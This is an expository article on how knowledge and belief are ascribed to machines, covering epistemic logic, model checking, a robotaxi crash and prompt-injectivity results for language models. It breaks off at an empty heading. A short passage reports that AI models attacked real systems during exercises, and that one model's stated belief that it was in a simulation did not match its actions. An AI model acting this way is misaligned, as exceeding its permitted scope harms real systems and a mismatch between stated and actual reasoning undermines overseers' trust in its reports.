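# Ascribed knowledge and internal belief in learned AI systems

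## What it means to say that a machine knows or believes something

Computer scientists and philosophers use "know" and "believe" of machines in several senses. In formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove facts about systems, a machine knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation compatible with the machine's current internal state. An outside observer applies this definition, and the machine need not compute the fact, represent it or act on it. Belief in the everyday sense is what an agent itself takes to be true. Whether the formal definition captures everyday belief now matters in practice, because engineers deploy neural networks whose inner workings nobody wrote by hand and want to establish what those networks know and believe before relying on them.

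Ascribed knowledge and internal belief can differ, as they seem to have done in a crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. A human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian, who then fell into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked too late, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her some 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from the investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. A wide-angle camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected the legs briefly but neither classified nor tracked them, and its collision detector had wrongly registered a side impact. The car finally stopped because the software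 registered an anomaly in the car's motion, but the software did not recognise that a person was trapped. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure.

Did the car know that someone was underneath it? It had begun tracking a pedestrian more than half a minute before the impact, lost track of her just before hitting something in its own lane, and now had images of a person's legs. An engineer looking at the same data would conclude that a person lay under the car, but the car drove as if nobody were there.

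The text a language model produces about itself is a further kind of evidence about what it believes. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an assessment of incidents in which its models had attacked real computer systems during security exercises. One model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. But its environment contained clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and Anthropic judged its actions consistent with knowing this.

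### Possible situations, propositions and proofs

The usual way to make such questions exact is to consider the different ways things could be, described as fully as the topic requires. Philosophers call these possible situations possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) uses the example of Zoe, whose yard may contain a hen, a dog, both or neither, which makes four situations. A proposition is the set of situations in which it holds, so "There is a hen in the yard" is the set of the two situations with a hen. The proposition that both animals are there is the overlap of the hen set and the dog set. One proposition implies another when every situation in the first set is also in the second.

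Now suppose that the hen always clucks, the dog never barks, and Zoe can hear the yard but not see it. Only the hen is there. Zoe hears clucking, which rules out the two situations without a hen and leaves two, one with a dog and one without. She knows that there is a hen because both remaining situations include one, but she does not know whether there is a dog because only one of them includes a dog. All we need to know about Zoe's mind is which situations she can tell apart, so the same calculation applies easily to a machine, with the contents of its memory in place of what Zoe hears.

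Whether a signal establishes a fact depends on which situations count as possible. If someone might be playing a recording of a hen, clucking doesn't establish that a hen is present. Likewise, whether the Cruise car's images established that a person lay beneath it depends on whether a shop mannequin under the wheels counts as a possibility.

Formal verification works with such lists on a large scale. An engineer writes a mathematical model of a system, giving its possible states and the steps between them, and then a requirement, such as that the car never moves while a person is underneath. A proof, which a computer program can often find, shows that no sequence of steps in the model violates the requirement. Unlike road tests, which sample some sequences, the proof covers every sequence in the model. It does not cover anything the engineer left out, such as people who vanish below the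 bumper. Requirements can also mention knowledge, such as that the car moves only if it knows that nobody is underneath. A verifier can check this too by comparing situations, as with Zoe.

### Knowledge and belief

People ordinarily distinguish knowledge from belief mainly by truth. Zoe can believe there is a hen in the yard when there is only a recording of one, but she cannot know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it uncontroversial that whatever is known is true, and says most philosophers would reject a formal model that violated this principle. Truth is not sufficient, since a lucky guess is not knowledge. Philosophers also usually take knowing to imply believing. It would be very odd to say that Zoe knows there is a hen in the yard but doesn't believe it.

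The verifier's definition of knowledge guarantees that whatever a machine knows is true, because the actual situation is always among those compatible with the machine's state. But the definition doesn't mention belief, so a proof that a machine knows something is not by itself a proof that the machine believes it. To infer belief from knowledge, one would first have to say what believing would be for a machine, and then show that knowing implies it.

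### Stored sentences and correlated states

Stanley Rosenschein's *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics* (1985) contrasts two ways of crediting a machine with knowledge. In the interpreted-symbolic-structure approach, which was current at the time, a machine knows a fact if its state encodes a sentence of some formal language that expresses the fact, or if such a sentence follows from the encoded ones by the rules of a suitable logic. The alternative, the situated-automata approach, analyses knowledge as a relation between the state of the machine and the state of its environment over time. An analyst still uses logic to describe this relation, but from outside the machine.

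*The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) reprints a small example of Rosenschein's that illustrates the difference. A machine has a memory location with two fields. The first is 1 or 0 and marks whether the entry counts. The second is a number, which the designer intends as a lower bound on the age of someone called Fred. The value (1, 14) means that Fred is at least 14, and (0, 14) means nothing. Suppose the location now holds (1, 20), and everyone aged 18 or over in this environment can vote. Then Fred can vote in every situation in which the location has that value, so the machine carries the information that Fred can vote, even if it contains no sentence about voting. Infinitely many other facts follow from the same entry, such as that Fred is at least 19 or at least 18 and a half, and the machine carries them all without storing any of them separately.

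All this assumes that the entry is right, and Rosenschein shows how a designer can guarantee it. Let *M*(*v*) be the proposition that the designer attaches to a memory value *v*, and *I*(*u*) the proposition attached to an input *u*. Let *S* take a proposition to whatever must hold one tick later, and let *R* take a proposition to a memory value whose attached proposition follows from it. The designer starts the memory at a value that represents the initial conditions, and builds the circuit so that its next value is always *R*(*S*(*I*(*u*) ∩ *M*(*v*))). The new value therefore represents what must hold at the next tick, given what the input and memory jointly imply. A small but complete formal verification shows that the memory is correct at every tick, because the starting value is correct and, if memory and input are correct at one tick, the memory is correct at the next.

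Rosenschein's method was meant to make robots faster, because a robot that derives facts from a database of premises while it moves often cannot keep up with its surroundings. The method does the logic in advance, when a compiler builds the circuit, so the finished machine only has to update its memory. In *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986) report that even in machines that store no formulas, knowledge in this sense can satisfy S5, a standard logic of idealised knowledge.

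Knowledge in this sense may be of no use to the machine that has it. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, call the notion "external". A process cannot answer questions based on such knowledge, which is a tool for the designer who reasons about the system. Someone who asks the machine with the age entry whether Fred can vote may get no answer, because the machine may have no circuit that compares the number with 18.

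### Why neural networks invite the second approach

A neural network is a program that turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sums. The numbers each layer produces are called activations. During training, the network runs on many examples, and the weights are adjusted slightly each time to move the output closer to what the trainers want. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input.

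*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats belief, like hope and desire, as a propositional attitude, meaning a stance that an agent has towards a proposition. Some attitudes are active at a given moment, and others are dormant until something activates them. If a network has beliefs, researchers would look for the active ones in its activations.

To read knowledge off stored sentences, an observer needs to know where the sentences are and what they mean. In a classical AI program, the designer chose the notation and wrote the sentences, or the rules that produce them. Nobody did this for a trained network. Its weights result from adjustments made during training, and no documentation lists the number, or the pattern across thousands of numbers, that stands for "there is a person under the car". Researchers can search for such patterns only by experiment. The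 sentences in a language model's prompt and output are not a list of what it takes to be true, because a prompt can be full of falsehoods, and in Anthropic's case the model's statements about its situation did not fit its actions.

The situated-automata approach ascribes knowledge to a machine based on how its states correlate with situations in the world, so the machine does not need to store a list of what it knows. This makes the approach attractive for analysing networks, since their states occur in some situations and not in others. Rosenschein says explicitly that the framework can be used to analyse existing machines as well as to build new ones.

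Besides the difficulty of describing a chatbot's environment, this account faces a problem with how trained systems use information. Rosenschein's designer decides what each memory value means and builds the rest of the machine to choose its actions using that information. Training does not guarantee this connection between information and action. An observer may be able to recover information from a network's activations that the later layers do not use. The Cruise car had the images, but no later stage of its software used them to keep the car still.

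### McCarthy on ascribing beliefs

McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, distinguishes when it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine from when it is useful. Ascribing a belief is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure, understand or predict its behaviour, or repair or improve it. Ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure but most useful for those whose structure is "very incompletely known", a description that fits today's networks rather well.

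McCarthy's famous example is the thermostat, to which he ascribes exactly three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and the goal that the room should be OK. He ascribes to it no beliefs about the weather, whether the heat is on, or its own beliefs. The thermostat need not understand the concept of "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language, not to the thermostat. McCarthy concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to thermostats to understand them, and says that the example is partly a provocation. The ascription does have one modest benefit, which is that the same three beliefs describe thermostats that measure temperature by very different mechanisms.

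Ascribing beliefs to a machine can also guide repairs. When the upstairs of McCarthy's house grew too hot, one hypothesis was that the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, and another was that the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Both were sensible things to check, but the actual cause was a stuck valve.

To keep the practice from becoming arbitrary, McCarthy lists criteria for a good assignment of beliefs to a machine's states. The beliefs should be as consistent as possible and include obvious consequences of one another. They should make the machine's behaviour look like a somewhat rational pursuit of its goals. They should also be few, so that stones get none. A machine believes something if all the reasonably good assignments agree on it. (McCarthy notes that the philosopher Daniel Dennett had expressed very similar views about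 the reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines.)

McCarthy also considers a thermostat whose wires to the furnace someone has cut. He would like to say that it still knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so helps with the repair by locating the fault in the connection. The Cruise car also had the relevant information and failed to take the right action, but the investigators found nothing broken. If we choose beliefs for the car that make its conduct look rational, the natural choice is that it had been in a side impact and could safely pull over. If we go by correlation instead, the same car knew at that same moment that there was a person underneath.

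The words "know" and "believe" can refer to five different notions here. *Ascribed knowledge* is what an outside observer credits a machine with knowing because it is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in its present state. *Explicit knowledge* is what the machine can itself compute or has stored in a form it can use. *Logical belief* is belief as formal logic idealises it; such beliefs may be false, but they are always consistent and include everything that follows from them. *Represented belief* is content that a network's activations encode and that affects what the network does. *Behavioural belief* is whatever an observer must suppose the system takes to be true to make the best sense of its behaviour. Some of these differ even for a controller that stores two sensor readings but brakes on the first alone.

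## Ascribed knowledge: what the machine's state rules out

Suppose a vehicle has two sensors, each reading 0 or 1, and an obstacle is in the way exactly when the readings differ. The controller stores both readings but brakes exactly when the first is 1. It therefore stops the vehicle on a clear road when both sensors read 1, and drives it into an obstacle when only the second does. The stored readings are enough to determine whether there is an obstacle, but the braking does not depend on whether there is one.

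### Runs, points and local states

Computer scientists usually model such a machine as an "interpreted system". In *Symbolic Model Checking for Temporal-Epistemic Logics*, Lomuscio and Penczek (2007) trace this kind of model to independent work by Parikh and Ramanujam, by Halpern and Moses, and by Rosenschein, whose situated automata are an early version of it.

At any moment the agent is in some local state, which for the controller is the content of its memory. The environment also has a state, and the two together make up the global state. With *n* agents, the global state is ⟨*e*, *l*₁, …, *l*ₙ⟩, where *e* is the environment's state and *l*ᵢ is the local state of agent *i*. A run is one complete history of the system, with a global state for each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on. A point (*r*, *m*) is time *m* in run *r*. The system is the set of possible runs. The modeller specifies which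 basic facts, such as "there is an obstacle", hold at each point.

The two-sensor controller has four runs, one for each pair of readings. Its memory is empty at time 0 and contains the readings at time 1, when the controller either brakes or does not.

Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if the agent has the same local state at both. (The word suggests someone who looks at two situations and cannot tell them apart, but the definition requires only that the two states be equal.) All the points indistinguishable from a given one make up the agent's information cell at that point. If *K*φ stands for "the agent knows φ", the definition of ascribed knowledge is this:

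*K*φ holds at (*r*, *m*) if and only if φ holds at every point (*r′*, *m′*) where the agent has the same local state as at (*r*, *m*).

Sergot (2008), in *‘Interpreted Systems’ and Epistemic Logic*, suggests also reading it the other way round, so that the agent fails to know φ when φ is false at some point where the agent has the same local state. At time 0, for instance, the controller's memory is empty in all four runs, but only two of them contain an obstacle, so the controller does not know whether there is one.

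### The two-sensor controller

At time 1, each of the four possible memory contents occurs in exactly one run. Every information cell therefore contains a single point, and the controller knows whatever is true at that point.

| Readings | Obstacle? | What the controller knows | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | no | the way is clear | does not brake |
| (0, 1) | yes | there is an obstacle | does not brake |
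| (1, 0) | yes | there is an obstacle | brakes |
| (1, 1) | no | the way is clear | brakes |

At (0, 1) the controller knows there is an obstacle and does not brake, and at (1, 1) it knows the way is clear and brakes. Someone who watched the vehicle only at (0, 0) and (1, 0) would think it worked.

If the controller stores only the first reading, it still brakes exactly when that reading is 1, so the two versions behave identically in every test drive. But a stored 0 is compatible with both (0, 0), where the way is clear, and (0, 1), where it is not. A stored 1 is compatible with (1, 0) and (1, 1), which differ in the same way. Every cell contains a point with an obstacle and a point without one, so this controller never knows whether there is an obstacle. All the knowledge about obstacles in the table came from the second reading, which the original controller stored but never used.

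The controller that stores both readings has no circuit that compares them, so it could not report the obstacle. Its knowledge is "external" in the sense of Fagin and colleagues. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, make the same point about processors in a network: a processor can have this kind of knowledge without being aware of it or computing anything to obtain it. By this standard even a wire can know things. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, admit that this may seem strange but find it useful to ascribe knowledge to wires.

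### Why this knowledge obeys S5

Having the same local state is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive (every point shares a local state with itself), symmetric (if *x* shares a local state with *y*, then *y* shares one with *x*) and transitive (if *x* shares a local state with *y*, and *y* with *z*, then *x* shares one with *z*). It therefore divides all the points of the system into cells that never overlap. From this, Fagin and colleagues prove in the textbook each of the properties that make up S5, the standard logic of idealised knowledge, and the proofs are very short.

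Whatever the agent knows is true (*K*φ → φ), because a point always lies in its own cell. This needs only reflexivity.

If the agent knows φ and knows that φ implies ψ, then it knows ψ, because φ and "φ implies ψ" both hold at every point in the cell, and so ψ does too. The agent also knows any fact that holds at every point of the system. Both rules follow from defining knowledge as truth throughout some set of points, so neither requires the relation to be an equivalence. Halpern and Moses note that, by the second rule, even an agent whose state never changes, and so cannot distinguish any point from any other, knows every fact that is true at all points. A stone therefore knows all such facts under the definition of *K*, although McCarthy chose his criteria for ascribing beliefs so that stones would have none.

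The remaining two properties concern the agent's knowledge of its own knowledge. If the agent knows φ, it knows that it knows φ (*K*φ → *KK*φ). Whether *K*φ holds depends only on whether φ holds throughout the cell, and all points in a cell share that cell, so *K*φ holds at all of them or at none. Similarly, if the agent does not know φ, it knows that it does not know φ (¬*K*φ → *K*¬*K*φ). In that case φ is false somewhere in the cell, so *K*φ is false at every point in it. The first proof uses transitivity, and the second also uses symmetry.

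These last two properties sound like self-awareness, but they require nothing of the sort. Take the controller that stores only the first reading, at (0, 1). It does not know that there is an obstacle. It also lacks this knowledge at (0, 0), the only other point where it stores a 0. So it knows that it does not know, and it does this with one bit of memory and no circuit that inspects anything. Philosophers have argued that S5 is wrong for human knowledge, partly because people do not know all the consequences of what they know and can be unaware of their own ignorance. Fagin and colleagues acknowledged these arguments in 1986 but replied that the axioms are not controversial for the external notion, and the proofs bear them out. (Closure under consequence becomes a real problem once *K* has to stand in for belief.)

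### How a program checks what a machine knows

A model checker is a program that takes a model of a system and a formula and determines whether the formula holds in the model. Lomuscio and Penczek give the procedure for formulas that mention knowledge. To find where an agent knows φ, the program goes through four steps:

1. It computes the reachable global states, by starting from the initial ones and adding successors until no new states appear.
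2. It finds the reachable states in which φ is false.
3. It collects every reachable state in which the agent has the same local state as in one of those.
4. It returns all the other reachable states. In these the agent knows φ.

The two-sensor controller is small enough to work through by hand. It has eight reachable states, because each of the four pairs of readings occurs once with an empty memory and once with the readings stored. Let φ be "there is an obstacle". φ is false in the four states with readings (0, 0) or (1, 1), before and after storage. Two of these have an empty memory, so step 3 adds the other two states with an empty memory. The stored pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) add nothing, because no other state has the same memory. That makes six states. The remaining two are the stored pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which are the only states where the table ascribes knowledge of an obstacle.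 If the controller stores only the first reading, step 3 brings the total to all eight states, so none remain.

The program evaluates longer formulas from the inside out. Consider the requirement that whenever the controller knows of an obstacle, it brakes. The program finds the states in which the controller knows of an obstacle, removes those in which it brakes, and checks whether any are left. For the controller that stores both readings, (0, 1) is left, so the requirement fails. The controller that stores only the first reading satisfies the requirement because it never knows of an obstacle, but it still hits the same obstacles. An engineer who relied on this requirement alone could therefore get the design to pass by deleting the second reading, without making the vehicle any safer.

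The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the program, so the checkers avoid listing the states of realistic systems one by one. They assign each state a string of bits and represent a set of states as a yes-or-no function of those bits. They store this function as an ordered binary decision diagram, which is a decision tree shrunk by merging its repeated parts. For a fixed order of the variables, each function has exactly one such diagram, so the checkers can test whether two sets are equal by comparing their diagrams.

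A popular test case is the dining cryptographers problem. Three cryptographers learn that someone has paid for their dinner, and they want to find out whether it was one of them or the US National Security Agency, without exposing a colleague who paid. Each pair of neighbours flips a coin that only the two of them can see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins he can see match, but anyone who paid announces the opposite. If the number of announced mismatches is odd, a cryptographer paid. The protocol must ensure that after an odd count, every cryptographer who did not pay knows that one of the others did, but does not know which. Lomuscio and Penczek report that model checkers can verify this for eight or more cryptographers, with around 10³⁶ states.

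The best-known tools at the time were MCK and MCMAS. More recently, *Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems Modeled By Epistemic Process Calculus* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a language for describing systems of several agents and an algorithm that checks requirements about what the agents know and what they can bring about.

### Whose memory, and which runs

Someone has to decide what should count as the agent's state before a model checker can test what the agent knows. In *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013), the inputs to the checking problem are a model, a formula, and a "view", which fixes the information that the agent's knowledge is based on. The choice of view can change the result.

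Halpern and Moses discuss two natural choices for the view. One is the agent's current local state, which Rosenschein and Kaelbling use. The other is the agent's complete history, which consists of its initial state and every message it has sent or received. Suppose both sensors send their readings to the controller, which keeps the first and discards the second. At (0, 1), the controller knows that there is an obstacle if the view is its complete history, but not if the view is its current state. Halpern and Moses favour complete histories for proofs that a task is impossible, because this view ascribes to processors as much knowledge as any view can. If processors cannot perform an action even with all that knowledge, they cannot perform it at all. But the current local state is the better choice for deciding what a machine believes now, because a complete history includes readings that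 the machine has forgotten and that cannot affect what it does next.

Knowledge also depends on which runs the modeller includes. Suppose the controller stores only the first reading, and the modeller excludes the run with (1, 1) because he or she decides that the two sensors never both read 1. The only remaining point with a stored 1 is (1, 0), where there is an obstacle. So whenever the controller brakes, it now knows that there is an obstacle, although its memory and wiring are unchanged. If the modeller also excludes the run with (0, 1), the controller knows in every remaining run whether there is an obstacle.

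Adding a run to the model can also remove knowledge. If the modeller of the controller that stores both readings thinks of a fault, they might add a fifth run in which the road is clear but the second sensor has jammed at 1. The stored pair (0, 1) then occurs once with an obstacle and once without, so the controller no longer knows of the obstacle at (0, 1), even though the controller itself has not changed.

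People also come to know more as possibilities are ruled out, but normally something has to happen to them first. The textbook's main example is a puzzle about children who may have mud on their foreheads and can see every forehead but their own. If their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, a child who sees only clean foreheads knows that hers is muddy, because the announcement rules out the case in which nobody is. She had to hear the announcement to learn this, whereas the controller received no new information when the modeller crossed out (1, 1).

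This does not make knowledge arbitrary, because a modeller seldom picks runs one at a time. For Halpern and Moses, the set of runs follows from assumptions about the system and how it interacts with its environment. *Interpreting Knowledge-based Programs (Extended Version with Proofs)* (2023) likewise evaluates knowledge only over the states that a system can reach from its initial states. Such assumptions can be right or wrong. If the sensors never both read 1, the controller's stored 1 does guarantee an obstacle. That guarantee depends on the road and the sensors as much as on the controller, so nobody could discover it by examining the controller alone.

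Which laws of knowledge hold can depend on which runs a system allows. Fagin and colleagues showed this in 1986 with an example about two robots, Alice and Bob. Alice does not know whether some fact *p* is true, but she knows that Bob knows *p* if it is true and cannot tell if it is false. S5 permits this state of knowledge. Suppose that *p* is about the weather, that Alice and Bob each observe the weather independently and then talk, and that neither forgets anything. If *p* were false, neither would know that it was. Yet Bob could truthfully tell Alice "I don't know *p*", and she would conclude that *p* was false. Two observers cannot learn about the weather just by talking if neither knew anything about it beforehand, so *p* must be true. This argument works in every situation compatible with Alice's state, so she knows *p* after all. That contradicts the assumption that she does not,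 so no run of such a system puts Alice in this state.

Now let *p* be "the line between us works". Alice sends "Hello" and Bob receives it, so Bob knows *p*. Alice cannot tell whether her message arrived, so she does not know *p*. But she knows that if the line works, Bob knows it does, and that if it is broken, Bob cannot tell, since for all he knows she never sent anything. Alice's state was impossible when *p* was about the weather. It is possible here because a broken line, unlike the weather, affects which messages can arrive. Fagin and colleagues prove that S5 is incomplete for systems that meet three assumptions: agents never forget, their starting states come from independent observation of the environment, and the environment does not affect what happens afterwards. Such systems obey laws beyond those of S5. If any one of the assumptions fails, S5 is complete again.

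### Knowing the next state

Alechina and Logan, in *Computationally grounded account of belief and awareness for AI agents*, argue that the definition of *K* credits agents with far too much. They accept that it gives the right answer in simple cases. If an agent has a variable recording that it has paid a bill, then it has paid in every global state where the variable has that value, so the agent knows that it has paid. But they call this a "very roundabout" way to reach the answer. What the agent knows was supposed to depend on its own state, so looking at that state should be enough, but the definition requires a search through every global state that shares it.

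Alechina and Logan's more serious complaint is about facts that the agent has no record of. Suppose an agent's local state occurs in only one global state, and that global state has only one possible successor. Then the agent counts as knowing now everything that will be true in the successor. They object that even if the whole system is deterministic, the agent need not know this.

The two-sensor controller has this problem. Suppose each run lasts one more tick, in which the controller clears its memory and the vehicle hits any obstacle it has not braked for. The stored pair (0, 1) occurs at only one point, and a collision follows. So at (0, 1) the controller knows that there is an obstacle and that the vehicle is about to hit it. If the obstacle is a fence and the crash wakes the owner's dog a tick later, the controller also knows that the dog will wake. The more detail a machine's local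 state contains, the fewer points will share it, and the more the machine will know in this way about matters unrelated to its design.

Defenders of *K* can reply that they offered it as a tool for designers, not as psychology. Halpern and Moses hold that there is no single correct definition of what it means for a processor to know a fact, and they mention a stricter one, on which a processor knows only what appears explicitly in a designated part of its storage. A designer who finds (0, 1) in the controller's memory can infer that a crash is coming. *K* correctly records that the memory, together with the model, supports this inference, but the designer makes the inference, not the controller.

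Designers do reason in this way, and Sergot's lecture notes give an example. A sender transmits one bit to a receiver over a channel that can lose messages but not alter them. The sender repeats the bit until an acknowledgement arrives. The receiver waits for the bit and then sends acknowledgements forever. For each value of the bit there are three global states: the receiver does not have the bit yet, the receiver has it but the sender has no acknowledgement, or the sender has the acknowledgement. When the sender's state is "0, acknowledged", the only possible global state is one in which the receiver has the 0. So the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit, and it can safely stop. The receiver must keep sending acknowledgements because its state is the same whether or not they have arrived, so it never knows that the sender knows this. The analysis works even though neither device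 contains anything that represents the other's knowledge.

Secrecy makes an even stronger case for the external notion of knowledge. Sergot points out that in cryptography, what matters is whether an agent has enough information to decode a message in principle, rather than whether it has done so. The dining cryptographers want their colleagues' states to leave open who paid, however clever those colleagues may be. A definition of knowledge that counted only what the colleagues had worked out would be too weak to guarantee this.

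It is fair to call this method roundabout for facts about a machine's own variables, but less fair for facts about the world. Nothing inside the controller shows that (0, 1) means an obstacle. Someone has to establish this by looking at the situations in which (0, 1) occurs, which is the search Alechina and Logan object to. Their own account reads beliefs directly off memory locations, but the modeller supplies the meaning of each value in advance.

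The objection about the next state is different. The reply explains why *K* is a reasonable tool for designers, but only by giving up the idea that *K* describes what the agent itself takes to be true. Fagin and colleagues accept this limit in their textbook. They write that external knowledge is insufficient where agents have to act on their knowledge, because an agent that acts on what it knows must be able to compute it.

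## Why a language model counts as knowing everything in its prompt

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one of the more likely tokens to the text, and repeats. Its context window is the text it can process at once. Here, "prompt" means everything in that window, including what the model has written so far.

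We can treat such a model as an agent in an interpreted system. Its weights are the same in every run, while the prompt and the surrounding world vary. The definition of *K* then has a surprisingly strong consequence:

1. Whether the model knows a fact depends only on its local state.
2. Different prompts put the model in different local states, so all the points in an information cell have the same prompt.
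3. Suppose the prompt determines φ, meaning that φ is true at all points with that prompt or at none of them.
4. Then if φ is true, it is true throughout the cell, and the model knows it.

Suppose the prompt asks for the smaller prime factor of 8,633. The answer is 89, because 89 × 97 = 8,633. That equation holds at every point of the system, so any agent counts as knowing it, including a stone. "The answer to the question in the prompt is 89" is false at points where the prompt asks something else, so the stone doesn't count as knowing it, but the language model does once it has read the question. The model also counts as knowing the solution to any sudoku in its prompt, and whether any program in its prompt will ever stop, although no algorithm can determine this for all programs. The weights and the prompt together determine the probabilities for the next token, so the model counts as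 knowing those probabilities before it has computed them. Alechina and Logan objected to the same kind of result, in which agents know their next state.

The argument depends on different prompts producing different local states. This is trivially true if the context window is part of the local state. But one could object that the context window is only the model's input, and that its state is better identified with the activations it computes from that input, particularly those from which it predicts the next token. The claim that different prompts produce different states would then need a proof.

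### One vector for the whole prompt

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the prompt and updates these vectors layer by layer. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector. The model predicts the next token from the last token's vector in the final layer. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, this vector has 4,096 numbers.

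One would expect this vector to lose information about the prompt. Attention blends many vectors into one, and other steps rescale vectors in ways that can make different inputs come out the same. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that for almost all settings of the weights, no two prompts within the model's length limit produce the same final vector. (A function is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output.)

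The proof uses real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series near every point. Polynomials and exponentials are real-analytic, and so is any function built from real-analytic functions by adding, multiplying, dividing by something that is never zero, or applying one to the result of another. The usual components of a transformer are all built this way, so for any fixed prompt, the final vector is a real-analytic function of the weights.

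Now take two different prompts *s* and *s′*, and let *r*(*s*; θ) be the final vector for *s* when the weights are θ. Define

*h*(θ) = ‖*r*(*s*; θ) − *r*(*s′*; θ)‖²,

which is zero exactly when the two prompts collide. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a plane. Polynomials in one variable are the simplest case. Unless such a polynomial is zero everywhere, it has finitely many roots, and a number picked at random from an interval has probability zero of being one of them.

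To show that *h* is not zero everywhere, we need only one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in the last token, weights that pass that token's vector through separate them. If they differ only in earlier tokens, we can set the attention so that the last position copies the first token at which they differ. Each pair of prompts therefore collides only on a set of weights with zero volume. There are finitely many pairs within the length limit, so the union of these sets also has zero volume, and randomly chosen starting weights fall outside it with probability one.

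Training for any finite number of steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1, has zero probability of moving the weights into one of these sets, so the probability of a collision stays zero. A step of gradient descent, the standard training method, replaces θ with θ − η∇*L*(θ), where *L* measures the model's error and η is the step size. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this map is locally invertible outside a set of measure zero. It can therefore stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it can't flatten the region into a set with no volume.

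The theorem covers networks both before and after training. A network with random weights, which outputs gibberish, therefore also counts as knowing that the answer to the question in its prompt is 89. *K* gives the untrained network the same knowledge of facts determined by the prompt as it gives the trained one.

### Collision tests and text recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, other web text and program code, and compared the last token's vectors for every pair of texts, about 5 billion in all. They found no collisions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last, while the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. In two smaller models, they also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors, extended each with every token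 in the vocabulary, and compared the results. They found no collisions there either, among more than 343 billion pairs per model. But they checked only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

In another test, they took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and put each before the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The predicted next word was always "dog", but the final vectors all differed, and in Llama-3.1-8B the closest two were 6.2 apart. So according to *K*, the model knew every fact that the passage determined, even though the passage didn't change the predicted next word.

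If every prompt has its own vector, one can in principle work back from the vector to the text. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to do this efficiently from the last vector alone, but they give an algorithm, SIPIT, that uses the vectors at all positions in one layer. Each vector depends only on the tokens up to its position, so SIPIT can recover the text from left to right. It tries candidates for the first token until the model produces the observed vector, fixes that token, and moves on to the next. A text of *T* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* takes at most *T* × *V* trials. In practice, SIPIT uses gradients to guess good candidates. It recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, and in two larger models it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search method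 on GPT-2 Small and recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly. SIPIT recovered every prompt in their comparison and was at least 27 times faster.

But SIPIT recovers only the text. Someone who applies it to a model that has just read the factoring question gets the question back and still has to find the factors.

### Rounding and other exceptions

Collisions are possible if someone sets the weights by hand, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial vector. The proof also doesn't cover activation functions that aren't real-analytic, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so has a sharp corner at zero. This matters little in practice, because all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed use real-analytic activation functions.

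Rounding is a more serious gap, because the theorem treats weights and activations as exact real numbers. Engineers often round further by quantising a model, which means storing its numbers with very few bits. Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights of several models to 8 and 4 bits and still found no collisions. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) rounded the activations instead, and again found no collisions at 8 bits. At 4 bits, however, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

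Counting shows that some collisions must exist even at normal precision. A vector of *d* numbers with *b* bits each can hold at most *d* × *b* bits, as *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) notes for memories of fixed size. With 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, it holds at most 65,536 bits. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token of a prompt can take up to 17 bits to specify. Beyond about 3,900 tokens, there are more possible prompts than possible vectors, and the model accepts prompts many times longer than that.

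When two questions with different answers share a vector, the model no longer counts as knowing either answer under *K*. But which questions share a vector depends on the rounding, not on whether the model can answer them, so this doesn't make *K* a better guide to what the model has worked out. The limited number of vectors also stops being a problem if the local state includes the vectors at all earlier positions, because that state grows with the prompt.

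### Coarser local states

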